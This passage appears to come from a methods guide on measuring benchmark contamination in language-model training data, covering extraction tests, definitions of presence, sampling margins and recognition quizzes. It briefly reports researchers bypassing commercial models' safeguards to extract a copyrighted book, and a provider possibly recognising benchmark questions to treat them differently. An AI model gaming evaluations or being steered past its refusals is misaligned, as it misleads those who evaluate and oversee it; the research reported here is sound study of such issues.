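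Researchers disagree about what such results mean. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model can complete a passage that was not in its training data under the usual definitions, which count overlapping runs of tokens. Morris and colleagues go further and attribute all the successes to general ability, because their models, when trained on a large corpus without duplicates, reproduced training texts no more often than new ones. Cooper and colleagues reply that neither group accounted for near-copies of the supposedly absent texts. The fall from 40% to 1% supports their argument. But even if they are right, a completed passage shows only that the item or something close to it was in the corpus, and an investigator still has to decide how close a copy must be to count.

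A model can also complete a short passage correctly without having seen it in training. When Cooper and colleagues checked only 10 tokens of each Wikipedia passage instead of 50, OLMo 2 got 7.54% right. To see how many of these successes came from ordinary predictability, they ran the same check on 5,000 passages from entries dated after the corpus ended, and the model got 1.84% right, about a quarter of the earlier rate. With 50 tokens, it completed only one of the newer passages, which turned out to contain text from the training data. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) describes 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the field's usual minimum. The answer to a multiple-choice question is often a single letter, which a model will get right a quarter of the time by guessing among four options.

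Text that a model produces can also come from the prompt instead of the training data. Cooper criticises a study of memorised books that counted five-word matches after prompting models with detailed summaries, some of which contained phrases from the book. In another case, an automated search for prompts made Llama 2 13B produce a famous line by hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues then used the same method to make it produce a remark that basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, after the model's training had ended.

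A long, distinctive text gives much safer evidence of training. *FictionalQA* (2025) used invented documents and checked whether models could supply the last 50 tokens. The models almost never could before training on the documents, and they succeeded more often as the documents were repeated in training.

### What comes between the corpus and the reply

Most people use a model that developers have trained further, typically by fine-tuning it on example conversations or worked solutions and then using reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that score well. Cooper notes that models adapted for chat tend not to produce training text under the standard tests, although additional fine-tuning can make them produce it again. The text may still be memorised, but the model has learned to respond to a prompt instead of continuing it.

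Reinforcement learning can also hide contamination while preserving much of the gain in score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned a small model on questions from six benchmarks. Its average score was 47.2%, against 38.4% for a model fine-tuned without those questions. Several detection methods at first identified which questions the researchers had used. Detection worsened after a short period of reinforcement learning on other questions, and continued to worsen with more of that training. The contaminated model still scored 45.6%, against 40.5% for a clean model with the same later training. The researchers added the questions during fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show how much of a trace from pretraining would survive.

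Later training stages, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, can also add benchmark items that were never in the pretraining corpus. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) studies how models memorise data from these stages, so a successful lookup may point to fine-tuning data. Items used in reinforcement learning may be harder to find. As *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) explains, earlier stages train a model to give the observed text a high probability, but reinforcement learning does not. Unless an investigator can test the model as it was before these later stages, the result describes all of its training data together.

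Commercial systems may also block the reply. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, prompted four of them to continue the opening of a copyrighted book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused. But when the researchers bypassed the safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, so its refusal did not mean that the text was absent.

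Web search causes the opposite problem, because a system can find an item online while it is answering. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested Google's Gemini Deep Research on 100 questions from MedQA, a medical benchmark. For 60 of them, it opened web pages containing both the question and the answer. On another medical benchmark, a different system found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. A correct answer found this way is not evidence of what was in the training corpus. Switching search off solves the problem, as Walters did with the links to the university's own subscriptions, but this is possible only if the provider offers the option.

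An investigator also needs to know which model is answering. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a provider may secretly substitute a cheaper model for the advertised one, and that a dishonest provider could recognise benchmark questions and treat them differently. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes services that offer models from several companies through one access point, and cites measurements of unannounced downgrades and switches. A librarian can find out which part of Web of Science a subscription covers, but a tester whose questions go to two models may unknowingly combine results from two training corpora when calculating the share of questions flagged.

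### How much a failed lookup tells us

Suppose that 24% of a benchmark's items are in a corpus, so that an item picked at random has a 24% chance of being there. If a lookup fails, the chance that the item is there anyway is

*c*(1 − *s*) / [*c*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)]

where *c* is coverage, *s* is the test's sensitivity and *f* is its false-positive rate. For a library search, we can use the earlier example of a librarian who finds 97% of the documents a database holds, and assume no false matches. For a model, we can use the OLMo 2 results, with 0.04% as the false-positive rate for 50 tokens. That is the cautious figure that Cooper and colleagues derive from their one apparent false match.

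| Lookup | Chance the item is there after a success | Chance the item is there after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Library search | 100% | 0.9% |
| Model, 50-token continuation | 85% | 23.9% |
| Model, 10-token continuation | 56% | 22.9% |

A failed library search lowers the chance that a text is present from 24% to less than 1%. A failed 50-token lookup in the model lowers it by only about a tenth of a percentage point, which is why Cooper and colleagues say that failing to extract a text is not evidence of its absence. These rates come from Wikipedia passages in one model, and would be different for a benchmark with hundreds of copies online or for a chatbot that refuses to recite. An investigator therefore has to measure a test's error rates on the model being investigated, using items like those in the benchmark.

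## Defining presence and choosing the items to test

An investigator has to decide what counts as a copy of a benchmark item before looking for copies. This choice can greatly change the estimate. In one open corpus, coverage of the same benchmark is zero under a strict matching rule and 34% under a looser one.

### One item in several forms

Here is an invented item from a mathematics benchmark: "The lighthouse at Cape Orrin flashes once every 12 seconds. How many times does it flash in 5 minutes?" The answer is 25. A corpus might contain any of the following.

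| Form | Text in the corpus |
|---|---|
| Question with answer | The question, word for word, followed by "25" |
| Question alone | The question on a quiz page that prints no answers |
| Answer alone | "25" |
| Source passage | "Cape Orrin Light, built in 1871, shows a white flash every 12 seconds." |
| Paraphrase | "A light at Cape Orrin gives one flash each 12 seconds. Work out the number of flashes in five minutes." |
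| Translation | "Le phare du cap Orrin émet un éclat toutes les 12 secondes. Combien en émet-il en 5 minutes ?" |
| Near-duplicate problem | The same question with "15 seconds", followed by "20" |

Librarians face a milder version of this choice. Walters, for example, counted bibliographic records and full texts separately. A question alone resembles the bibliographic record because it identifies the item but lacks the most useful part. A question with its answer resembles the full text, and a paraphrase resembles an early draft. A near-duplicate has no good counterpart in libraries. A librarian would never count a different article because it used the same method, but someone who has learned to solve the 15-second problem can also solve the 12-second one.

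Matching the answer alone is useless for the lighthouse item, because every large corpus contains the number 25. In programming benchmarks the answer is a piece of code, which may be long enough to recognise. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) compares a benchmark of programmers' questions, each paired with code, against a separate training set. Among the benchmark items from the site FastCode, 14.15% match the training set only in the code, 6.60% only in the question, and 2.08% in both. Coverage is therefore 2.08% if both parts must match, 8.68% if the question is enough, and 22.83% if either part will do. If the exact question must appear together with its exact code, coverage is zero. Much of the matching code is common boilerplate, so the highest figure is weak evidence that the items themselves were in the training set.

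### How much of an item has to match

Researchers can try out different definitions on corpora that anyone can search. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search engine for 46 terabytes of text and used it to look for 24 benchmarks. They searched only for the question, or for the passage in a reading-comprehension test, because answers are often too short to identify an item. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and calculated

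η = pieces that occur in the corpus / all pieces of the question

They called an item "dirty" if η was at least 80%, "suspicious" if it was between 20% and 80%, and "clean" if it was below 20%. The pieces do not have to come from the same document.

The lighthouse question has 102 characters and gives ten such pieces. If the corpus has an exact copy, η is 100%. If it has only the near-duplicate, with 15 seconds instead of 12, η drops to 10% because nine of the ten pieces include the changed number, and the rule marks the item clean. In a question of 1,000 characters, the same change would affect about nine pieces out of more than 150, and the item would still be dirty. The same threshold therefore requires a much closer match for short items than for long ones.

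The next table shows coverage of five benchmarks in DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte corpus filtered from about a decade of web crawls. The first column of figures counts only dirty items, and the second also counts suspicious ones. For test sets with more than 1,000 items, the figures come from a sample of 1,000.

| Benchmark | Coverage at η ≥ 80% | Coverage at η ≥ 20% |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 40.1% | 41.0% |
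| MMLU (academic and professional exams) | 27.7% | 41.9% |
| CoQA (questions in conversation about a passage) | 18.4% | 56.0% |
| MBPP (beginner Python tasks) | 0.4% | 13.2% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 0% | 34.1% |

Changing the threshold barely affects the result for SQuAD, because its passages tend to be either wholly in the corpus or absent from it. CoQA moves from third place to first. HellaSwag can appear clean or one-third contaminated depending on the threshold, so either result reported alone would reflect the threshold as much as the corpus.

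Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues had met the same difficulty in *Latxa* (2024), when they checked a Basque training corpus for 12 benchmarks. Because the items varied so much in length, they did not choose a single match length. They dropped very common words and reported the share of items with a match at several lengths. For QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, the share was 97.1% for runs of three words, 71.0% for five and 16.4% for ten. For EusReading, a set of reading exercises, it fell from 88.1% at five words to zero at 57.

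Etxaniz and colleagues then decided not to count the QNLI items. The sentences came from Wikipedia, which was in the corpus, but they had not found the questions and answers alongside them. This is the source-passage case from the lighthouse table. Excluding the items lowers coverage from 16.4% to zero, even though the search results are the same.

### Whether the answer came too

Xu and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o-mini to sort the dirty items by the text around the match. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% had the question and the correct answer in the benchmark's own form, another 2.1% had the answer in other words, and 10.9% had no answer. In CC-2025-05, a Common Crawl snapshot from early 2025, the figures were 58%, 6.2% and 30.2%. Requiring the answer to appear too would remove about a seventh of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline and about a third in CC-2025-05. These shares may understate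 how often the answer was available, because they gave the model only one passage per item, with 400 characters on each side of the match, and another copy of the item could have included the answer.

GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, is an example of how such a gap can arise. Most of its dirty items in CC-2025-05 come from a single Hugging Face dataset that reuses the questions with deliberately wrong solutions, to test whether models can spot mistakes. A model trained on that page would have seen the questions with the wrong answers.

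Between 1% and 3% of matches, depending on the corpus, were accidental. For example, Xu and colleagues found the commonsense benchmark question "Where do you buy vegetables?" in an unrelated list of practice sentences. Accidental matches also occurred in the FastCode comparison, where all 46 exact matches between questions were generic titles of 12 words or fewer, such as "Copy an array". Known-item searching needs items with a stable identity, which very short items lack because two people can easily write the same one.

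### Which corpus, and which share

Coverage also varies surprisingly widely between corpora. Xu and colleagues found 2.7% of their SQuAD sample in CC-2025-05 and 33.0% in CC-2025-08, two Common Crawl snapshots from the same few months. For MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the figures were 0.6% and 7.8%. Most developers that use Common Crawl do not name the version, so an outsider who searched one snapshot as a stand-in could be wrong by a factor of ten. A developer that combined many snapshots would have every item found in any of them, except those its filters removed.

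Developers often report the share of training documents that contain a benchmark item, which is easy to confuse with coverage, the share of benchmark items that appear in at least one document. The first can be tiny when the second is high. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models trained on up to 22 trillion tokens, and a search of the training data for benchmark items. The search compares runs of eight tokens and scores each item's question, answer and passage separately, so a document with only the question gets a lower score than one with all three. In the worst-affected dataset, 0.026% of documents contained a match. The search found 117,227 matches for MMLU, which has about 14,000 test questions, so this could mean about eight copies of every question or hundreds of copies of a few.

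### Rewordings, translations and related problems

Searching for exact runs of text misses paraphrases, and estimates of how much that matters vary widely. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb-Edu, a 1.4-trillion-token corpus, for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. Exact matching flagged 338 of them (13.2%). Their own method, which also accepts passages where some words differ slightly in meaning or a word is missing or added, flagged 36 more. The researchers read all 36 and confirmed 29, of which 18 were light rewordings and 11 were the same problem with different numbers. For example, one MATH question asks for the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11, and the corpus has the same question with 139 and 19, followed by the solution.

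Counting those 29 raises coverage only from 13.2% to 14.3%, but this may understate how much rewording matters. The method compares texts word by word and in order, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States" and would miss a thorough rewrite.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) applied a far broader definition to the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They count a training text as a "semantic duplicate" of a test item if learning to solve the text is enough to solve the item, even if the story, wording or programming language differs. A harder problem that includes the test item also counts. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, found the training texts closest to each benchmark item, and asked a language model to judge whether the pairs were duplicates.

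By this definition, all of MBPP was in the training data, along with 75.9% of 468 competition problems from CodeForces. A search for exact copies would have found very little of this overlap. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published filters on the duplicate pairs, and none removed more than 6.5% of them. They found no duplicates of any kind for MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries.

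The CodeForces figure depends heavily on how many training texts the researchers checked for each problem. They found duplicates for 28.4% of problems when they considered only the closest text, and for 75.9% when they checked the closest 100 in each of five datasets. They describe their figures as lower bounds because the judge missed many true duplicates in a hand-labelled sample. However, checking more candidates also makes false matches more likely. If the judge wrongly accepted one pair in 100, checking 100 candidates would be enough to flag 63% of problems that had no duplicate. A second, stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many such errors. The MBPP result is less vulnerable to this error because about 90% of its tasks had a duplicate as their closest match.

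Neither figure measures coverage of a pretraining corpus in the sense used here. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of the data from Olmo 3's later training stages but only a 1% sample of its pretraining data. An item with a single copy in the full corpus has a 1% chance of appearing in that sample, and it would need 69 copies to have an even chance. Their most striking exact matches, covering at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic set of logic puzzles, were in a reinforcement learning dataset, so they would not count if presence were defined as presence in the pretraining corpus.

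The broadest definition may also be of little use for measuring coverage. One MBPP task asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain such functions, whether or not anyone copied the benchmark. Coverage of 100% then shows that the tasks are common. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on small models for robots and other devices, uses a narrower definition. It counts a training example only if its meaning and its task both match those of the benchmark item, and it excludes related problems written independently. Spiesberger and colleagues would probably count the lighthouse problem with 15 seconds wherever it came from. Under the narrower definition, its origin would matter, and outsiders usually cannot find it out.

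Translation can hide nearly all the overlap between a test set and training data from a text search. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) measures this overlap for a filter that detects attempts to manipulate chatbots. One of its test sets has Russian and English versions made from the same original items. The Russian version has 27.1% overlap with the training data, compared with 0.07% for the English version. For the same reason, the English source documents for *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a training corpus in 36 languages, were searched for benchmark items before translation.

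### A working definition

People can disagree about cases even when they share a written definition. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) sorts contamination into five types by the safeguard each defeats, and reports a test in which two outside coders applied the scheme using a fixed manual. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their median score was 0.21, and no variable scored above 0.35. One coder who repeated the work scored 0.84 against their own first pass, so a coder could be consistent and still disagree with the other. Many of the disputes were about whether a category applied at all. Before testing starts, an investigator would do well to write down borderline cases with a ruling on each, and to have two people classify some of the same items.

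There is no standard definition of presence. For an outsider testing a closed model, the most practical choice is probably to count an item as present if the corpus contains a near-verbatim copy of the question, with or without its answer, using a threshold such as the 80% rule. Tests that ask a model to complete a text depend on wording, so they may be able to detect such copies. Requiring an exact copy would be too strict. Liu and colleagues showed that models can complete passages after training only on near-copies, and each of those completions would count as a false positive. Including translations and related problems would be too loose, because these tests would miss almost all of them.

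The investigator can report those other forms separately, along with questions that come with their answers if the answers are long enough to test. The same definition of presence must apply to the reference items used to measure the test's errors. Otherwise, the investigator would correct the flagged share with error rates measured under a different definition.

### The list of items

For most benchmarks, the published test set is the list of items. The investigator still has to record the version and the split, because many benchmarks also publish training items, which developers may use openly. For ARC and GSM8K, for example, the K2 team counted only matches with the test split.

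If the aim is to learn about a developer's data in general, the test list should include benchmarks that the developer had no reason to remove from that data. The K2 team searched its data for 208 benchmark entries but removed matching documents only for the 27 that belong to the 18 benchmarks on which it reported results. Coverage of those 18 would be near zero for near-verbatim copies and, like OpenAlex's 95%, would be a poor guide to anything off the list.

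Very short items are a problem for any definition based on wording. An investigator can reasonably drop them, but should report how many were dropped and state that the result is coverage of the remaining items only. Keeping the short items as a separate group preserves more information.

### How many items to draw

A simple random sample gives every item on the list the same chance of selection. Suppose for now that the presence test never makes a mistake. The 95% margin of error then follows from the same calculation as for Walters's 125 works, and is widest when coverage is 50%. For 400 items it is

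1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points either way. This assumes that the benchmark is much larger than the sample. If it has only 1,000 items, a sample of 400 already covers two-fifths of it, and the uncertainty concerns only the other 600. For *n* items tested out of *N*, statisticians allow for this by multiplying the margin by

√((*N* − *n*) / (*N* − 1)) = √(600 / 999) = 0.775

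which brings it down to 3.8 points. A librarian seldom benefits much from this correction, because the documents on the list stand for a far larger literature. A benchmark is usually the whole population of interest.

| Items tested | Benchmark of 500 | Benchmark of 1,000 | Very large benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.8 points | ±9.3 points | ±9.8 points |
| 200 | ±5.4 points | ±6.2 points | ±6.9 points |
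| 400 | ±2.2 points | ±3.8 points | ±4.9 points |

This calculation is unreliable when coverage is close to zero, since a sample with no hits would give a margin of zero. In that case, dividing three by the sample size gives a better upper limit on coverage, at 95% confidence. If none of 400 items is present, coverage could still be as high as 0.75%. Xu and colleagues found no dirty items among 1,000 from HellaSwag, so up to about 0.3% of the full test set could still be dirty.

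### Dividing the list into strata

Coverage often differs sharply between parts of a benchmark. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that 175 of the 450 logic questions in its tests (38.9%) shared a run of 13 words with the training data, while none of the mathematics or commonsense questions did. The logic questions and some of the training examples came from the same pool. The team had checked its other sources for overlap but not this one, because it assumed the pool was only for evaluation. An average over the three groups would depend mostly on how many logic questions the tests included.

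In stratified sampling, the investigator divides the list into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 items takes 300 from old public exams, of which 90% are in the corpus, and has 700 newly written ones, of which 10% are. Overall coverage is

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34%

A simple random sample of 400 items would estimate this to within 3.6 points. Sampling each stratum in proportion to its size, with 120 items from the exams and 280 from the new questions, reduces the margin to 2.3 points because the mix of exam and new questions no longer varies from sample to sample. If both strata had the same coverage, stratifying would not reduce the margin, but it would do little harm.

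The investigator can also draw equal numbers of items from each stratum to get a decent estimate for the smaller one, but must then weight the results. With 200 items from each, the test would find 180 of the exam questions and 20 of the new ones. Pooling them gives 200 out of 400, or 50%. Multiplying each stratum's coverage by its share of the benchmark and adding the results gives the correct figure, 34%.

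It seems most useful to group items into strata by when their text first became public, where it came from and how freely it circulates. Xu and colleagues found no dirty items from AIME-2024, a high-school mathematics competition, in two older corpora, but three of its 30 problems were dirty in CC-2025-05. The relevant date is when the text first appeared, which may be years before the benchmark's release if its creators collected existing exam questions. Items that first appeared after a model's training data ends have zero coverage by definition, so testing them gives no information about coverage, but they are valuable for measuring false positives.

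Restricting circulation lowers coverage but doesn't guarantee that it is zero. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, comes with a request not to post its questions online, but four of its 448 questions were dirty in CC-2025-05. One of the four was in a blog post that quoted it with permission. For programming problems, difficulty may be worth adding, because Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates more often for the easier CodeForces problems.

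### Items that arrive in batches

Copies of benchmark items tend to appear together in the same documents. In the K2 team's data, 565 matches with one set of reasoning questions about judging causes came from 32 documents. If a developer's filter drops one such document, it can remove many items from the corpus.

Batches matter most when the investigator samples by batch. It might seem convenient to pick 20 web pages at random, each the source of 20 benchmark items, and test all 400 items. But items from the same page, like works cited by the same paper, tend to share the same fate. The variance of the estimate grows by a factor of approximately

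1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of items per page and *ρ* is the correlation between the presence of two items from the same page. If *ρ* is 0.5, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, and the 400 items are worth about as much as 38 drawn independently. At 50% coverage the margin is 15.9 points instead of 4.9.

Drawing individual items at random from the full list avoids this if the investigator wants to know only about this benchmark and this corpus. The margin of 3.8 points for 400 items out of 1,000 then holds however the copies are spread over pages. It does not apply to other benchmarks or to the developer's next corpus, which may contain a different set of pages. SQuAD, for example, asks several questions about each passage, so one page can add several items. Its coverage is 2.7% in CC-2025-05, with a sampling margin of about one point, but 33.0% in CC-2025-08, far outside that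 margin.

### Testing every item

Many benchmarks are small enough to test in full. AIME-2024 has 30 items, the programming benchmark HumanEval has 164, GPQA has 448 and MATH-500 has 500. Testing every item removes sampling error and shows which items the test flags, so others can check them. It does not correct the test's own errors. If half of a 1,000-item benchmark is in the corpus and a test with no false positives detects 60% of the items that are there, the flagged share will be about 30% whether the investigator tests 400 items or all 1,000.

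Sampling is worthwhile when each item takes a lot of time or money to test. Some tests need thousands of replies per item from a commercial model, and others need a person to read the results. At five minutes an item, checking 400 MMLU questions by hand would take 33 hours, and checking all 14,000 would take nearly 1,200. An investigator can also run a quick test on every item and a careful one on a random sample, which should include items that the quick test did not flag. Yoneda and colleagues read only the extra items that their soft search had flagged, so they could not learn how many copies both searches had missed.

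## Tests that stand in for a lookup

Once an investigator has a list of items, they must judge whether each one was in the training corpus. A presence test puts some or all of an item's text through the model, turns the result into a score, and flags the item if the score passes a threshold. Some tests need only the replies that any user can read. Others need the probability that the model gives to each token of a text the investigator chooses. The most demanding tests require training the model further or comparing it with other models trained for that purpose.

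Much of this work comes from research on membership inference, which means guessing from a model's outputs or probabilities whether a given text was in its training data. Researchers call a text that was in the training data a member. They usually report a test's accuracy as its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The AUC describes how well a test ranks texts, but an estimate of coverage depends on the sensitivity and false-positive rate at the one threshold the investigator uses.

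### Completing or filling in an item

The simplest test is to give the model the opening of an item and have it continue. Cooper and colleagues did this with Wikipedia passages and OLMo 2. Their 50-token check made almost no false matches but missed more than 99% of the passages that were in the corpus.

*Time Travel in LLMs* (2023), an early attempt by Shahriar Golchin and Mihai Surdeanu to test benchmarks this way, added a control. The investigator gives the model the opening of each item twice. One prompt names the benchmark and the split, and the other asks only for a continuation. If an item is merely predictable, the model should do about equally well both times, so a much closer match after the first prompt suggests memorisation. In one example, GPT-4 completed the item word for word when the prompt named the benchmark, but not when the name was left out. The control can miss memorisation,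 though, because a model that learned an item from a page that never mentions the benchmark may gain nothing from the name.

Long continuations are a hard test because one wrong token prevents an exact match. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) instead asked for a single word, in a test they called a name cloze. They took passages of 40 to 60 tokens from novels, each containing one character's name and no other names, hid the name and told the model to supply it. The passages gave almost no help in guessing the name. Always answering "Mary", the most common name, would be right 0.6% of the time, and a team member who tried the task without looking anything up got nothing right.

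Chang and colleagues ran the early study closest to known-item sampling. They used 571 works of fiction in several groups, including novels published before 1923, bestsellers and novels by Black authors. They drew 100 random passages from each book and asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 the same question about each one, which cost about $400 in total. GPT-4 supplied the right name for 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% of those from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. It averaged 24.4% for the novels from before 1923, 3.3% for bestsellers and 1.7% for the novels by Black authors.

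A librarian would finish by counting the books found, but Chang and colleagues gave each book a percentage and set no threshold for counting it as found, so their study has no figure for coverage. A threshold would have been hard to choose. Among books from before 1928, GPT-4's accuracy correlated at 0.74 with the number of Google results for phrases from the book, so a low score may mean only that a book has few copies online. The models' wrong answers also tended to be names from books they had memorised, so a model could get a character with a famous name right by luck.

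One result confirms that the test can detect a book in a corpus. BERT, an older Google model, scored close to zero on nearly every book but got 13% of the names right in *Fifty Shades of Grey*. Google had trained it partly on BookCorpus, supposedly a collection of free books by unpublished authors. Chang and colleagues searched BookCorpus and found the novel there.

To use the same idea on a benchmark, an investigator has to hide something that a capable model cannot work out. In the lighthouse question, the investigator could hide "Orrin". If the question came with the options 25, 30, 60 and 300, hiding 25 would test arithmetic, because 25 is the answer. Hiding 60 would be little better, because it is 5 × 12 and an obvious wrong answer to include. The best option to hide is 30, because it has no special connection to the question.

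### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real problem in open-source Python software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a much more persistent reproduction test, in which one model questions another. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's number, description, tests and original human-written fix. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to try to get the same details from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model graded the replies from no contamination to strong contamination. In the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the model it was questioning.

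All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's number, produced the corrected line of code and its position in the file. OpenAI concluded that all of them had seen at least some of the tasks or fixes in training, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

The audit is good evidence that the training data included some of this material, but it doesn't estimate how much. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks flagged. Allowing fifteen attempts by a questioner that knows the answer should make the test more sensitive, but it also creates more chances for a false match. In the published GPT-5.2 example, the prompt revealed most of the fix, which was to stop a login function from querying the database when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 also included a check for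 a missing password, which is stronger evidence because that check was not in the prompt.

The source-passage problem applies here too, because the tasks come from public code repositories and a model could have learned a fix from the software's history without seeing the benchmark. OpenAI ran the same procedure on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and found fewer and milder cases, so the procedure does not flag everything. But this comparison can't provide a false-positive rate, because the SWE-bench Pro tasks are not known to be absent from the training data.

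### Picking out the original

*DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a multiple-choice test to check whether a model recognises a text, which is easier than reciting it. The test needs only the model's replies. The researchers took passages from 165 books and had Claude 2 write three paraphrases of each. The tested model then had to pick the original from the four versions. Because models tend to favour certain positions, such as option A, the researchers asked each question in all 24 possible orders. They compared the share of correct answers for each older book with the average for books published after the model's training ended, and treated a significantly higher share as a sign that the book was in the training data.

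For older books, ChatGPT picked the original passage from four options 72% of the time and Claude 2.1 did so 73% of the time. On the same passages, a version of the name cloze gave 31% and 39%. Asking for a continuation after 32 tokens gave 1% and 8%, even though a continuation had to be only 80% similar to count. These percentages are not sensitivities, because nobody outside the companies knew which of the older books were in the training data. Their chance baselines also differ, since guessing would pick the original from four options a quarter of the time but would almost never get a name right.

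The usual correction for guessing is

(*a* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

where *a* is the share of correct answers and *g* is the share that guessing would produce. With *g* at 25%, ChatGPT's 72% becomes 63%, which is still about twice its name-cloze result.

But 25% is the right value for *g* only if nothing except memory distinguishes the original from the paraphrases. Ten people who tried the task averaged 34%, so they found the difference hard to see. Newer models are much better at spotting it. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) applied DE-COP to 34 technical books from O'Reilly Media, which Tim O'Reilly founded. On books the models could not have seen, accuracy ranged from 31% to 78% across models. One likely reason is that a capable model can tell a human author's prose from a machine's paraphrase.

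The correction depends heavily on the guessing rate, *g*. If a model picks the original in 85% of questions, the corrected figure is 80% when *g* is 25%, but only 32% when *g* is 78%. A high guessing rate also leaves little room for memory to raise the score. Rosenblat and colleagues still got an AUC of 0.82 for GPT-4o on the books' paywalled text and concluded that the model recognised it. But with so few books, the interval around that figure runs from 0.60, not much better than guessing, to 0.96, nearly perfect.

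The result also depends on which model writes the paraphrases. Claude 2.1's AUC was 0.948 when Claude 2.0 wrote them and 0.884 when ChatGPT did. A model may be able to rule out text that resembles its own writing.

### From books to single items

A benchmark item is more like a passage than a book, and DE-COP does much worse on passages than on books. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) used DE-COP to classify 600 single passages with GPT-3.5, and DE-COP scored between 58 and 63 out of 100 on the three measures reported. On whole books, its AUC had averaged 0.921 across five other models.

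Averaging can produce a gap of this size by itself. Suppose a model picks the original 60% of the time for passages it was trained on and 45% of the time for others. With one question about one passage, the AUC is 0.575. Duarte and colleagues used about 34 passages per book. Averaging over 34 independent passages reduces the random variation by a factor of almost six and raises the AUC to about 0.9, although the model's accuracy on each passage is unchanged. Accuracy figures for books therefore can't be applied to benchmark items.

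In *Data Contamination Quiz*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) designed a recognition test specifically for benchmarks. Each question has five options: the original item, three versions in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms, and "none of the provided options". They test 100 items from each benchmark, or every item if the benchmark has fewer than 100.

To deal with position bias, they first give the model a quiz containing only altered versions. Any of the first four positions that the model chooses less than a fifth of the time counts as non-preferred. They then put the originals in each non-preferred position in turn and take the highest score as their maximum estimate of contamination. For the minimum, they apply the correction for guessing, with *g* set to the share of times the model chose that position in the first quiz.

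Suppose a model chooses option B in 15 of 100 questions when no originals are present, and in 64 of 100 when B is always the original. The maximum is 64% and the minimum is

(0.64 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) = 58%

This test comes closer than the others here to estimating coverage, because it turns answers about separate items into a share of the benchmark. But its "minimum" and "maximum" are not true limits. The calculation assumes that the model recognises every item that was in its corpus, so real coverage could be well above the "maximum". It could also be below the "minimum", because the first quiz contains no originals and so cannot measure how often a model picks an unseen original just because it reads more naturally. DE-COP measures this with unseen books, and the O'Reilly study's result of up to 78% shows how large the effect can be. Keeping the best score from several positions also raises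 the estimate slightly.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports what may be an example of such an error. Its researchers used a version of the quiz on five multilingual benchmarks, with 100 items per language, and found high contamination for GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 on four of them. Results for a single benchmark differed greatly between languages, and the researchers suspected that the models had written poor altered versions in some languages. A poor alteration makes the original easy to spot even if it was not in the training data.

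### Scoring the probabilities

An investigator who can see token probabilities does not have to wait for a model to produce or choose the right text. The basic score is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gives to the *n* tokens of a text:

*L* = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token *t* | the tokens before it)

One test flags an item as part of the corpus if the model's loss on it falls below a threshold, meaning that the model predicts the text well. Simple, predictable text has a low loss whether or not it was in the corpus, so this test produces many false positives.

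Min-K% tries to avoid this by averaging only over the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. The idea is that an unseen text will usually contain a few very surprising tokens, while a text from the corpus will contain fewer. Here are invented probabilities for the start of the lighthouse question, treating each word as one token:

| The | lighthouse | at | Cape | Orrin | flashes | once | every | 12 | seconds |
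|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
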